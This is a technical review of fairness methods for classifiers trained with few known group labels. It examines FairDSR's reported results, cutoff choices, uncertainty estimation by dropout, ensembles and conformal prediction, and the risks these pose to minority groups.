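The CelebA results are close, and at least one figure is wrong. Using plain predicted groups gives an average gap of 0.008 with a reported standard deviation of 0.036. A gap cannot be negative, and seven non-negative numbers that average 0.008 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.021. The attribute classifier was also less accurate than a simple method that copies the sex of the most similar labelled records. It predicted sex with 83% accuracy, while the simple method reached 95%.

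On LSAC, the certain variant reduced an already small gap from 0.014 to 0.001, but the predictions it relied on all had probabilities of only about 63% to 69%. Even if these were well calibrated, roughly a third of the accepted groups would be wrong. Such labels would be unlikely to make a model fairer than the true groups do, so the small difference may be due to chance or an effect of removing records.

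The uncertain variant reduced the gap on Adult and CelebA but had almost no effect on COMPAS and LSAC. On Adult and CelebA, CGL had a far smaller gap and was at least as accurate, contrary to Kenfack and colleagues' claim that the variant offers a better tradeoff than the other methods on those datasets. The variant's main attraction is that the task classifier never uses a guess about anyone's sex.

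### Equalized odds gaps that are too small

The weighted variant's equalized odds gap on Adult is oddly smaller than its equal opportunity gap, and other methods show the same pattern. On Adult, training on true groups gives an equal opportunity gap of 0.021 and an equalized odds gap of 0.017, and plain predicted groups give 0.024 and 0.019. On COMPAS, plain predicted groups give 0.099 and 0.080. Defining the equalized odds gap as the larger of the two differences instead of their sum would not explain this, because for a single model the larger one cannot be below the equal opportunity gap either.

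Kenfack and colleagues seem to have measured the equalized odds gap as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, rather than their average, which could be smaller. On both COMPAS and CelebA, the unconstrained models have the same gap for equal opportunity and equalized odds, and the same standard deviation, as expected if the difference in true positive rates was the larger one in every run.

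The published code suggests another explanation. Kenfack and colleagues made the fairness measure a setting, so each run constrains one of demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. If each column of results comes from models trained for that column's measure, an equalized odds gap can be smaller than the equal opportunity gap beside it. But then no row describes a single model that a lender could use, and it is unclear which model's accuracy the row shows.

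This cannot be the whole explanation, because one method that uses no group labels, and so involves no choice of fairness measure, has an equal opportunity gap of 0.160 on Adult and an equalized odds gap of 0.100. Some of the figures may be errors. The demographic parity results are safer to rely on, since they do not depend on a choice between formulas.

### How guesses could beat true groups

Kenfack and colleagues report that FairDSR can outperform training on the true groups on most datasets. In the table, the "certain" variant beats training on the true groups on both measures on CelebA and LSAC. FairDSR also did better in the random forest experiments, which compared whole tradeoff curves. With adversarial debiasing, however, training on the true groups gave the better curve on COMPAS.

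According to Kenfack and colleagues, predicted group labels for some people could be more useful than true labels for everyone because fairness constraints on people whose group is uncertain push the decision boundary in ways that harm accuracy or fairness. Jung and colleagues' second proposition suggests one way this might happen. People whose features reveal nothing about their group add nothing, on average, to the gap between groups, so their true labels only add random noise to the gap measured during training. Removing these people reduces the noise. The benefit should be small on Adult, which has 27,400 training records, and larger on COMPAS, which has about 3,400.

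FairDSR could also do better for reasons that have nothing to do with the certainty of the groups:

- The constraint may be weaker. It covers only the people whom the lender keeps, and the model may still treat the others unequally. Suppose the cutoff removes half of each group, and the model has no gap among the people it keeps. A gap of 0.17 among the rest would produce an overall gap of 0.085, the figure on COMPAS. A weaker constraint usually leaves accuracy higher.
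- FairDSR has an extra setting to tune. Kenfack and colleagues searched for the best cutoff between 0.1 and 0.7. A cutoff of 0.7 is above the highest possible score, so it keeps everyone and amounts to using all the predicted groups. The search can therefore choose between that and several alternatives, while training on true groups has no such choice.
- Removing records changes what the task classifier learns, whatever their groups. In an experiment with another uncertainty measure, an unconstrained random forest trained only on the confident Adult records was one to two points more accurate than one trained on all of them, and its demographic parity gap grew from 0.08 to at least 0.109.

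In the last result, removing people whose predicted group was uncertain made the model less fair, so the fairness constraint must have reduced the gap. But removing them also raised accuracy, which could explain part of FairDSR's better tradeoff between accuracy and fairness.

Removing records can affect fairness in other settings too. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) compares methods for handling missing values in datasets that include Adult and COMPAS. On average, deleting incomplete rows led to fairer models than filling in the missing values.

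Three further comparisons would help to separate these effects. The first would train on the same people with confident predictions but use their true groups, to show how much the remaining wrong predictions matter. The second would remove the same number of people, but at random. The third would learn from everyone's outcomes but apply the constraint only to people with confident predictions. *FairSplit* treats photographs without group labels this way. It also reports a control in which all the group labels were shuffled. The method then did no better than ordinary training, so its benefit came from the labels themselves. Kenfack and colleagues report no such control for FairDSR.

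The weighted variant comes closest to one of these tests because it keeps everyone in the data. Its result on COMPAS suggests that certainty is useful in itself, but the weights change how much each person counts towards accuracy as well as fairness, so this variant does not isolate the effect either.

### Choosing the cutoff

The best cutoff depends on how well the features predict group membership. On Adult, where most people's sex is easy to predict, Kenfack and colleagues found better tradeoffs between fairness and accuracy with lower cutoffs. On COMPAS and New Adult, a low cutoff improved fairness but reduced accuracy because it removed too much of the training data, so a higher cutoff gave the better tradeoff.

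| Dataset | Chosen cutoff | Lowest accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 91% |
| CelebA | 0.45 | 83% |
| COMPAS | 0.60 | 71% |
| LSAC | 0.66 | 63% |

To choose a cutoff for its own data, a lender has to train a task classifier with each candidate and compare their accuracy and fairness on people whose true groups it knows. It then needs other people with known groups to test the final model. The lender with 200 group labels must therefore divide them between training the attribute classifier, choosing the cutoff and testing the result. Kenfack and colleagues acknowledge that true groups may be unavailable for testing in practice. A lender could test with predicted groups instead, but these can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is, as they did in Awasthi and colleagues' experiments.

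### How few group labels are enough?

Kenfack and colleagues also varied the size of the labelled set on Adult, from 20% of the records down to 3%, or about 1,465 people. Accuracy fell slightly with fewer labels, but fairness held steady. Even with 3% labelled, FairDSR had a better accuracy-fairness tradeoff curve than simply using the predicted groups.

Adult is a favourable dataset for this test because sex is easy to predict from its other features. Awasthi and colleagues predicted it with almost 83% accuracy from just three features, and a model with so few features does not need many examples. Kenfack and colleagues limit their finding to datasets whose features predict the group. A shortage of group labels may do more harm where groups are harder to infer. In Moslemi and colleagues' image experiments, both accuracy and fairness worsened as the share of known group labels fell from 75%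 to 5%.

The 3% figure may also understate how many labels the method used. Kenfack and colleagues tuned the cutoff on 10% of the training data but do not specify which training data. If they used the task classifier's data, the tuning relied on the true groups of about 2,700 people, almost twice as many as the attribute classifier had. If they used the labelled set, they had only about 150 people at the 3% level, which is too few to compare cutoffs reliably, since the lender's estimate from 200 people had a margin of error of about 0.13.

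### Follow-up studies

The same researchers, Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, tested the idea behind the uncertain variant with a different kind of model in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). They used networks such as TabPFN, which other developers had already trained on large numbers of tables. TabPFN takes example rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training, so choosing the example rows replaces choosing the training set. The researchers trained an attribute classifier on 20% of each dataset and used only rows whose predicted group was uncertain as examples.

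The table compares this with ordinary example rows on eight tasks, most based on 2018 census survey data from Alabama. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.8 → 80.1 | 14.2 → 8.9 | 5.5 → 3.3 |
| CelebA attractiveness | 80.6 → 79.9 | 14.5 → 10.0 | 12.0 → 3.5 |
| Long commute | 70.5 → 70.0 | 9.8 → 8.3 | 8.1 → 6.7 |
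| German credit risk | 74.8 → 74.0 | 5.1 → 4.7 | 5.9 → 5.2 |
| Same address a year ago | 76.9 → 76.6 | 2.3 → 2.1 | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| Diabetes | 64.6 → 64.2 | 1.7 → 1.2 | 1.8 → 3.2 |
| Employment | 82.2 → 81.7 | 1.1 → 0.8 | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| Public health insurance | 84.7 → 81.6 | 1.8 → 2.1 | 5.1 → 7.8 |

The abstract describes a consistent improvement in fairness. The demographic parity gap fell on seven of the eight tasks, but by more than one standard deviation only on the first three. The equal opportunity gap rose on three tasks, though these increases were within the variation between runs. Kenfack and colleagues explain that the gaps on the diabetes and health insurance tasks were already small, and that their fixed setting did not suit these tasks.

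The health insurance task also counts against the original hypothesis. From ordinary example rows, TabPFN could predict sex with 91% accuracy, yet its demographic parity gap on the insurance task was under two points. Using the uncertain rows removed the information about sex as intended, lowering that accuracy to 43%, but the gap did not shrink. Making the group hard to predict seems to help mainly when the model was relying on group information.

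In the follow-up, Kenfack and colleagues added a comparison that the original experiments lacked, testing the methods with between 100 and 5,000 example rows. They report that choosing uncertain rows gave the smallest gaps at every size. With ordinary rows, the gap hardly changed beyond about 700 rows. The benefit of choosing uncertain rows therefore does not come merely from using less data. The follow-up did not test the main variant of FairDSR, which constrains the model on confident predictions.

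No independent team seems to have compared FairDSR with CGL on the same data since. The 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues lists both methods and the measures used to evaluate them, but gives no scores. *Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, introduces FDVAE, which separates the features related to the group from the rest before predicting missing groups. The paper compares FDVAE with six other methods, but not with FairDSR or CGL.

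FairDA, one of the six, also appears in the FairDSR experiments, so FDVAE and FairDSR can be compared indirectly. FairDA's demographic parity gap on Adult was almost the same in both studies, at 0.088 and 0.087. FDVAE reduced the gap to 0.068 with 84.1% accuracy, while FairDSR's weighted variant had a gap of 0.032 with 84.6% accuracy. This favours FairDSR, but the FDVAE experiments hid at most 40% of any group's labels and used different task classifiers. FairDA's gaps on COMPAS, 0.095 and 0.229, are largely not comparable because one study compared men with women and the other compared races.

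## Dropout, single-model confidence and conformal prediction compared

An overconfident attribute classifier can still work for FairDSR or CGL, because they apply a cutoff, which only requires the scores to be in the right order. A *probability-weighted estimate*, however, requires accurate probabilities, because it counts an applicant with an 80% chance of being a man as 0.8 of a man and 0.2 of a woman.

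### Right order, wrong numbers

Suppose an attribute classifier predicts that 300 applicants are men, with these invented results:

| Stated probability of being a man | Applicants | Actually men |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 90 |
| 95% | 100 | 75 |
| 90% | 100 | 55 |

Predictions with higher probabilities are correct more often, so the order is right. A lender that keeps the top 100 applicants gets 90 correct labels. But suppose a lender sets a cutoff of 90%, expecting at least nine in ten predictions to be right. It keeps all 300 applicants, and only 220 of them (73%) are men. A probability-weighted estimate would be 284 men and 16 women, but the actual numbers are 220 men and 80 women.

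Replacing the three probabilities with 90%, 75% and 55% would correct the estimate, but the top 100 would still be the same people. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that any recalibration that preserves the order leaves the accepted group unchanged. A common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant. It can reorder predictions slightly when there are many classes, but never for a single network with two groups. In their tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but hardly improved the choice of which predictions to accept. Averaging five separately trained networks improved that choice the most, because it changes the order.

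Rabanser and Papernot also calculate how well a perfect order would do. If an attribute classifier is right about 85% of people, as on Adult, this order would let the lender accept the predictions for those 85% without a mistake. Real scores fall short of this, partly because some people's group cannot be determined from their features.

### Single-model confidence on Adult

Kenfack and colleagues tested FairDSR on Adult with the confidence of a single network instead of Monte Carlo dropout. They kept people whose predicted group had a probability of at least 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and trained random forests on them. They call this a confidence interval, but it is an ordinary confidence threshold. The gaps became much smaller, but accuracy dropped sharply, and the tradeoff curves were worse than with dropout.

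They suspect that the network's probabilities were unreliable. A single network can be overconfident about wrong predictions, as CGL's attribute classifier was, and its low confidence may reflect only poor calibration or randomness in training.

Poor calibration and random variation in training need different remedies. If the network is overconfident, even a 90% threshold may exclude few people, and the result will resemble training on all the predicted groups. The lender could then try 95% or 99%. Random variation in training can cause the network to rank people incorrectly by confidence. Changing the threshold can't correct the ranking, but averaging several networks or dropout passes may help. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. A better test would keep the same number of people under each confidence measure, so that only the ranking differed.

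### How split conformal prediction works

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single predicted group with a *prediction set*, which may contain one group, both or neither. The user chooses an error rate, and the method uses known cases to decide how large the sets must be. In the *split* version, the lender with 200 labelled applicants would proceed as follows:

1. Train the attribute classifier on 101 of them and keep the other 99 for calibration.
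2. Give each calibration applicant a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to their true sex. If the classifier gives two applicants a 90% chance of being a man, the one who is a man scores 0.10 and the one who is a woman scores 0.90.
3. Choose an error rate, say 10%, and sort the scores. The 90th smallest becomes the limit. (With n calibration applicants and an error rate of ε, the position is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.)
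4. For each new applicant, calculate the score that each sex would have if it were the true one. Put every sex with a score at or below the limit in the prediction set.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set includes any sex with a probability of at least 30%. With an error rate of 30%, the limit would be the 70th smallest score. If that score is 0.35, the set includes only a sex with a probability of at least 65%.

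| Probability of being a man | Set at a 10% error rate | Set at a 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Man | Man |
| 68% | Man or woman | Man |
| 55% | Man or woman | Empty |

A two-member set means that the lender cannot rule out either sex at the chosen error rate. An empty set means that neither sex is probable enough to include. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) associates two-member sets with ambiguous cases and empty sets with cases unlike the training data. That interpretation does not suit the score used here, because the applicant with a 55% chance of being a man has a two-member set in one column and an empty set in the other, although only the error rate differs.

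With the error rate set at 10%, the sets contain the true sex at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new applicants come from the same source as the calibration applicants. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. The average covers women and men together, so the error rate can still be higher for one sex. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou, 2024) tries to correct this.

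The guarantee also covers sets of every size, whereas FairDSR uses only the single-member ones. A two-member set always contains the true sex and an empty set never does. The share of wrong predictions among single-member sets is therefore

(error rate − share of empty sets) / share of single-member sets

If 60% of sets have one member, none are empty and the error rate is 5%, then 5/60, or 8.3%, of the single-member sets are wrong. In their follow-up study, Kenfack and colleagues mistakenly treat a single-member set as correct with probability at least 1 − ε. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers also reported incorrect error rates for single-member sets. They add that this calculation is only approximate when a lender calibrates once on a small sample of people.

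### Fairness constraints on single-member sets

Kenfack and colleagues tested conformal prediction on Adult with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, using a tenth of the labelled set for calibration. They trained random forests with fairness constraints on the people whose prediction set contained only one group. All three error rates gave better tradeoff curves than either plain predicted groups or the true groups. The 5% error rate gave the best curve, which was close to that of Monte Carlo dropout.

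Lowering the chosen error rate makes single-member sets more certain only when that rate is below the attribute classifier's own error rate. With two groups, a person has a single-member set exactly when the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. In the lender's example, the threshold is about 70% at a chosen error rate of 10% and 65% at 30%. It falls to 50% when the chosen rate equals the classifier's own error rate, which lies between those two, and practically everyone then has a single-member set.

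If the attribute classifier in this experiment was wrong about 15% of people, as in the main experiment, the error rates of 10% and 20% fall on either side of that figure. Mostly the same people were probably kept at both rates, and only at the 5% rate would many more have been removed.

Conformal prediction therefore ranks people in the same order as the underlying classifier's confidence. Its advantage over single-model confidence in these experiments must come from a better threshold or from a better attribute classifier, which Kenfack and colleagues recalibrated for the conformal test. Conformal prediction does help with the threshold, because it uses observed mistakes to set it instead of assuming that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. In their follow-up, Kenfack and colleagues prefer conformal prediction partly because it needs no tuned threshold. But the lender still has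 to choose an error rate, and the follow-up varies that rate to trade accuracy against fairness.

### A fair model, or one that almost always gives the same answer?

Kenfack and colleagues also used the conformal sets to test FairDSR's uncertain variant, which has no fairness constraint. For comparison, they trained unconstrained models on everyone and on the people with single-member sets. These are the results for random forests on Adult:

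| People in the training data | Error rate | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | 82% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Single-member sets | 5% | 84% | 0.123 | 0.089 |
| Single-member sets | 10% | 83% | 0.109 | 0.119 |
| Single-member sets | 20% | 83% | 0.110 | 0.081 |
| Empty or two-member sets | 5% | 77% | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Empty or two-member sets | 10% | 77% | 0.006 | 0.017 |
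| Empty or two-member sets | 20% | 76% | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Kenfack and colleagues describe the difference between the gaps at the 5% error rate (0.123 and 0.009) as a 92% improvement in fairness for an 8% drop in accuracy. They take this as further support for their hypothesis.

About 76% of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would therefore be 76% accurate, and all its gaps would be zero because nobody would get the positive decision. The forest trained on everyone is six percentage points more accurate than that model, while the forests trained on uncertain people are at most one point more accurate. These latter forests may be fair only because they predict a low income for almost everyone.

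The Adult data make this plausible. They include each person's relationship to others in the household, and values such as "husband" and "wife" reveal the person's sex. The people whose sex is uncertain are therefore mostly those recorded as neither. Nearly half of the husbands and wives earn over $50,000, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others. A forest trained mainly on the others has few high earners to learn from, so it will probably predict few high incomes.

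The accuracy figures alone do not prove this, because a model could also reach 77% by predicting many high incomes and being right about slightly more than half of them. The share of people predicted to have a high income would show which explanation is right, but the published results table omits it.

The follow-up study provides better evidence for the idea. When Kenfack and colleagues gave TabPFN only example rows from Adult in which sex was uncertain, the demographic parity gap fell from 17.0 percentage points to 5.5. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%, still six points above a model that always predicts a low income.

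### How good are dropout's uncertainty estimates?

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces concern about neural networks' confidence to Guo and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident. Temperature scaling corrected this well on data similar to the training data. Monte Carlo dropout also addresses overconfidence, but its results depend heavily on how the developer sets it up.

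The dropout rate affects how much the passes vary and, as the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, how strongly training guards against overfitting. The rate that gives the most accurate predictions may therefore give uncertainty estimates that are too large or too small. The passes also use overlapping parts of one trained network, so they tend to agree even when they are wrong. According to the review, Monte Carlo dropout usually understates uncertainty about the model, especially for cases far from the training data.

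Uncertainty estimates also depend on the network's design. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested a related technique, which skips whole layers at random, on networks that locate objects in pictures. When the pictures changed from photographs to tattoos, one network's average entropy rose from 0.80 to 1.57. Entropy also rose in networks of another design, but they remained overconfident. Dropout itself gave similar results. A cutoff chosen for one attribute classifier may therefore not suit another, even with the same data and dropout rate.

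The main alternative is a *deep ensemble*, which averages several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on several datasets, including Adult. Its networks predicted income rather than sex, but they were small and used the same kind of tabular data as FairDSR's attribute classifier. It also tests a single network and BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its ten members share most of their weights.

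On Adult, BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble had the lowest calibration error. Blørstad and colleagues also tested how well each method's certainty scores ranked its predictions, by measuring accuracy on only the most certain predictions and then on larger and larger shares of the data. BatchEnsemble was the most accurate at every share, followed by the deep ensemble. Dropout beat the single network on the most certain predictions, but the two were almost equal on larger shares. On two smaller classification datasets, all four methods ranked predictions about equally well.

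These results suggest that FairDSR's attribute classifier might select people better with an ensemble. They also suggest that dropout should help more with a strict cutoff, such as FairDSR's on Adult, than with a lenient one, such as its cutoff on COMPAS. But Blørstad and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.1 for every dataset, and a tuned rate might have narrowed the difference.

Dropout can estimate uncertainty better than an ensemble. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) used simulated crashes of a car's bumper beam to compare a ten-network ensemble with dropout whose rates the network learned during training. The ensemble predicted more accurately but understated its uncertainty by more than a factor of two. Dropout's uncertainty ranges were wide enough to cover the true results, and it took a tenth as much computation to train.

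### When new people differ from the training data

An attribute classifier trained on branch applicants may meet different people online. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found in a large study that recalibration on the original data was not enough after such a shift, and that ensembles coped better. Newer experiments mostly agree. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained networks to recognise objects in small photographs and then tested them on heavily distorted versions. Calibration errors are in percentage points:

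| Method | Accuracy, original photographs | Calibration error | Accuracy, distorted photographs | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4 | 55.8% | 32.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1 | 57.8% | 25.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7 | 57.5% | 20.6 |

Dropout was better calibrated than a single network, and the ensemble was better still. But even the ensemble was unreliable on the distorted photographs. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its confidence there averaged about 78%, but it was right less than 58% of the time.

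BatchEnsemble barely outperformed a single network in this experiment, although it had the best results on Adult. Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the design of image networks makes it hard for BatchEnsemble's members to differ from one another. They acknowledge that this does not explain all of Zamyatin and colleagues' results, some of which came from a simpler network.

Blørstad and colleagues created a milder shift on Adult by moving people with extreme values of two important numerical features from the training data to the test data. BatchEnsemble again had the best uncertainty estimates, followed by the deep ensemble and then dropout. But the methods' estimates of model uncertainty hardly rose, so a lender could not have relied on them to detect the change in population.

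A simpler experiment shows that dropout can fail to flag unfamiliar cases as uncertain. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks to fit a curve and left out all the data from its middle section. The uncertainty estimated by two Bayesian methods rose in that gap, as it should. Dropout's estimate stayed almost constant, whether the network had 15, 50 or 150 data points. In a version with two input variables and 10,000 points, dropout made large errors in the region without data, but its estimated uncertainty was no higher there. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting weights gave more sensible uncertainty estimates, because their predictions differed most where data were scarce.

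These networks predicted numbers, and the measure of uncertainty was the variation between passes. FairDSR's entropy score depends on more than this variation, but it will still be low if all the passes confidently give the same wrong answer about an unfamiliar applicant, who will then pass the cutoff.

Ensembles have the opposite weakness if a developer relies only on disagreement between their members. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured how closely uncertainty tracked actual errors on simulated data, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in rank:

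| Size of the shift | Monte Carlo dropout | Five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Under the strong shift, the five networks disagreed where they made large errors. But they had apparently learned nearly the same solution under the smaller shifts, so their disagreement there gave almost no information about their mistakes.

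Shifts can also spoil the order of the scores, which a cutoff depends on. Rabanser and Papernot found that as they distorted photographs more heavily, the accuracy of the accepted predictions fell further below what a perfect ordering would give. The same happened with cancer images from a different hospital. Conformal prediction does not solve this problem, because its guarantee does not hold when new people come from a different source. A limit calculated from 99 branch applicants could lead to an error rate far above 10% among online applicants, and the lender would need to learn the sex of some online applicants to detect this.

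## When the attribute classifier is less sure about smaller groups

Even when new applicants resemble the training data, an attribute classifier may predict one group much less reliably than another. If the labelled set includes few members of a minority, predictions about them tend to be less certain, so a single confidence cutoff for everyone removes more of them.

Suppose the lender's unlabelled set contains 900 applicants from an ethnic majority and 100 from a minority. If 80% of the majority but only 30% of the minority pass the cutoff, the lender keeps 720 + 30 = 750 applicants, and the minority's share falls from 10% to 4%.

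A fairness constraint compares approval rates, so it still works when groups differ in size, but a rate based on only 30 people is imprecise. For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 people, compared with 10 points with all 100. The constraint also does not cover the 70 minority applicants whom the cutoff removed. If the lender approves 60% of the majority and 60% of the 30 minority applicants it kept, but only 40% of the other 70, it approves 46% of the minority overall, which is 14 points below the majority's rate.

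CGL would keep all 1,000 applicants and draw a random group for the 250 uncertain ones. If 10% of the draws are "minority" and every confident prediction is right, 55 applicants are labelled as minority, 18 of whom belong to the majority, and 63 minority applicants are labelled as majority. If approval rates within each group do not depend on how certain the group prediction is, a true 20-point gap in approval rates between the groups would look like 12 points during training.

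The classifier may also predict the wrong group for some minority applicants who pass the cutoff. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examines classifiers that give no answer when their confidence is low. A stricter cutoff raised average accuracy but sometimes lowered it for the groups with the least accurate predictions, because the models could be more confident in their wrong predictions for those groups than in their correct ones. If the lender's classifier confidently places 15 of the 30 minority applicants in the majority, only 15 of the original 100 count as minority in the fairness training.

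### FairDSR's check on representation

Kenfack and colleagues examined how the cutoff changes the mix of groups in FairDSR's training data. They found that the gap in representation between groups can grow as the cutoff tightens, and they attribute this to the classifier's greater confidence about well-represented groups. They argue that enough people from the disadvantaged group still have reliable predictions that tuning the cutoff can still give a good tradeoff. But in their impact statement they advise developers to check that the cutoff leaves no group out, and they acknowledge a remaining risk of disparate impact.

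Their fairness results partly support the reply. FairDSR's demographic parity gap on Adult is small when measured on all the test records, including people whose group was hard to predict. However, women make up about a third of Adult, so this is weak evidence about a minority of 10%. An average for all women could also hide worse treatment of the women whom the cutoff removed. Comparing approval rates for people above and below the cutoff, within each true group, would test this directly.

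### Coverage that is right only on average

Conformal prediction does not remove the problem if its guarantee covers only the population as a whole, as in Kenfack and colleagues' experiment. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to the majority, and prediction sets contain the true group for 95% of the majority but only 70% of the minority. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. Yet among 1,000 applicants, the sets miss the true group for 40 of the 800 majority applicants and 60 of the 200 minority applicants.

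*Mondrian* conformal prediction, which *Beyond Procedure* (2026) describes, calculates a separate limit for each group. The lender does not know a new applicant's group, but it can still use these limits. It compares the score for "minority" with the limit from minority calibration applicants, and the score for "majority" with the limit from majority ones. As before, each score is 1 minus the probability of that group. Suppose the common limit is 0.70, and the separate limits are 0.85 for the minority and 0.40 for the majority:

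| Probability of belonging to the minority | Set with a common limit | Set with separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Majority | Majority |
| 20% | Majority | Either |
| 50% | Either | Minority |
| 80% | Minority | Minority |

The separate limits make it harder to rule out the minority and easier to rule out the majority. FairDSR keeps only applicants whose prediction set contains a single group, so it would now keep the applicant at 50% and drop the one at 20%. But 90% coverage of the minority does not mean that 90% of the people labelled "minority" belong to it. If the probabilities are accurate, the label for the applicant at 50% has a 50% chance of being wrong.

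Separate limits also require applicants from every group whose membership is known. With 99 calibration applicants and a 10% minority, the lender would have about ten minority scores. For an error rate of 10%, the limit is in position 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to the tenth, which is the highest score, so one unusual applicant would determine the limit for the whole group. With fewer than nine minority applicants, the required position is past the end of the list, and the lender would have to include "minority" in every set. Avoiding this at an error rate of 5% requires at least 19 minority applicants.

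The guarantee does not extend to smaller categories within each group. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) points out that equal coverage for women and men can coexist with large differences between occupations. An attribute classifier could cover 90% of women overall but far fewer of those in mostly male jobs. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari and Wu, 2025) extends group-wise guarantees to overlapping groups, so a lender could ask for coverage by sex and by occupation at once, though it would still need enough labelled applicants in each category. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) explains that guaranteeing coverage for every possible combination of features requires strong assumptions that often fail.

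Equal coverage does not ensure fair decisions either. *Beyond Procedure* cites randomized trials in which people used prediction sets as decision aids and equalizing coverage led to unequal outcomes. A lender that equalizes coverage still has to measure its task classifier's gaps between groups.

### Unlabelled records can help the wrong group

FairDSR trains its attribute classifier partly on unlabelled records, which can widen differences in accuracy between groups. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) studied this effect in semi-supervised learning generally in *The Rich Get Richer*. A model trained on the labelled set gives mostly correct pseudo-labels to groups it already predicts well, so further training on them helps, but it gives more wrong pseudo-labels to groups it predicts poorly, and further training reinforces those mistakes.

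They measure the effect with a *benefit ratio*:

(accuracy with unlabelled data − accuracy with labelled data only) / (accuracy if every label were known − accuracy with labelled data only)

Suppose using unlabelled records raises accuracy for men from 80% to 88%, and labelling every record would raise it to 90%. Men's benefit ratio is 8/10, or 0.8. If accuracy for women falls from 60% to 58%, and labelling every record would have raised it to 80%, their ratio is −2/20, or −0.1.

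Zhu and colleagues support the explanation with upper bounds on the error, which lead to an approximate benefit ratio:

1 − (share of records with wrong pseudo-labels) / (√(2 ln(4/δ)/n_L) − √(2 ln(4/δ)/n))

n_L is the number of labelled records in the group, n is the total number of records in the group, and the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The denominator represents the benefit of more data. For a group with 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled records and δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.296 − 0.094 = 0.202. If the initial model mislabels 10% of the unlabelled records, 9% of all the group's records have wrong pseudo-labels, and the ratio is 0.55. If it mislabels 30%, the ratio is −0.33. The approximation compares worst-case bounds and assumes independent records, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

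Zhu and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. This resembles an attribute classifier's task, because the groups they compared were also the categories the network had to predict. With 25 labelled photographs of each kind, training on unlabelled photographs steadily improved accuracy for cars, while accuracy for dogs stayed low. Equal numbers of labels therefore do not guarantee equal gains, because some categories are harder to predict. When five of the ten kinds had only 12 labelled photographs each, accuracy for dogs fell.

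They also trained models to detect toxic comments and compared results by the race mentioned and whether the comment was toxic. With 400 labelled comments, three of the eight combinations of race and toxicity had negative benefit ratios. Balancing both the labelled and unlabelled comments reduced this to one, and when they also doubled the labelled comments to 800, none were negative. The standard deviation of the eight ratios fell from 19 percentage points to 8. But individual ratios were erratic. For toxic comments mentioning white people, the ratio rose from −10% to 34% when only the labelled comments were balanced.

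The more recent *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) starts from the same problem, that poor pseudo-labels for a minority can outweigh its few true ones when labels are scarce. It builds on methods that correct for this bias during training. The size of the effect in FairDSR is unknown because Kenfack and colleagues report only the attribute classifier's overall accuracy on each dataset. A developer could measure it by running the test of the consistency loss described earlier and counting the mistakes separately for each group.

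### Spread Spurious Attribute: a separate threshold for each subgroup

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tries to prevent large groups from dominating the training of the attribute classifier. Its method, SSA, aims to stop a task classifier from relying on a misleading association. In CelebA, for example, few blond people are men, so a network that predicts hair colour may learn to treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair. SSA divides people into subgroups by both outcome and attribute, such as blond men, and tries to raise accuracy in the subgroup where it is lowest.

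SSA needs the outcome for everyone, and the attribute only for the labelled set. For CelebA, it works as follows:

1. Split the labelled set in half, one part for training the attribute classifier and the other for validating it.
2. Split the unlabelled set into three parts. To predict sex in one part, train an attribute classifier on the labelled half and the other two parts. This prevents a classifier from labelling photographs whose pseudo-labels it has already trained on.
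3. During training, use a prediction as a pseudo-label only if its confidence passes the threshold for that subgroup. The threshold is 95% for the smallest subgroup, here blond men.
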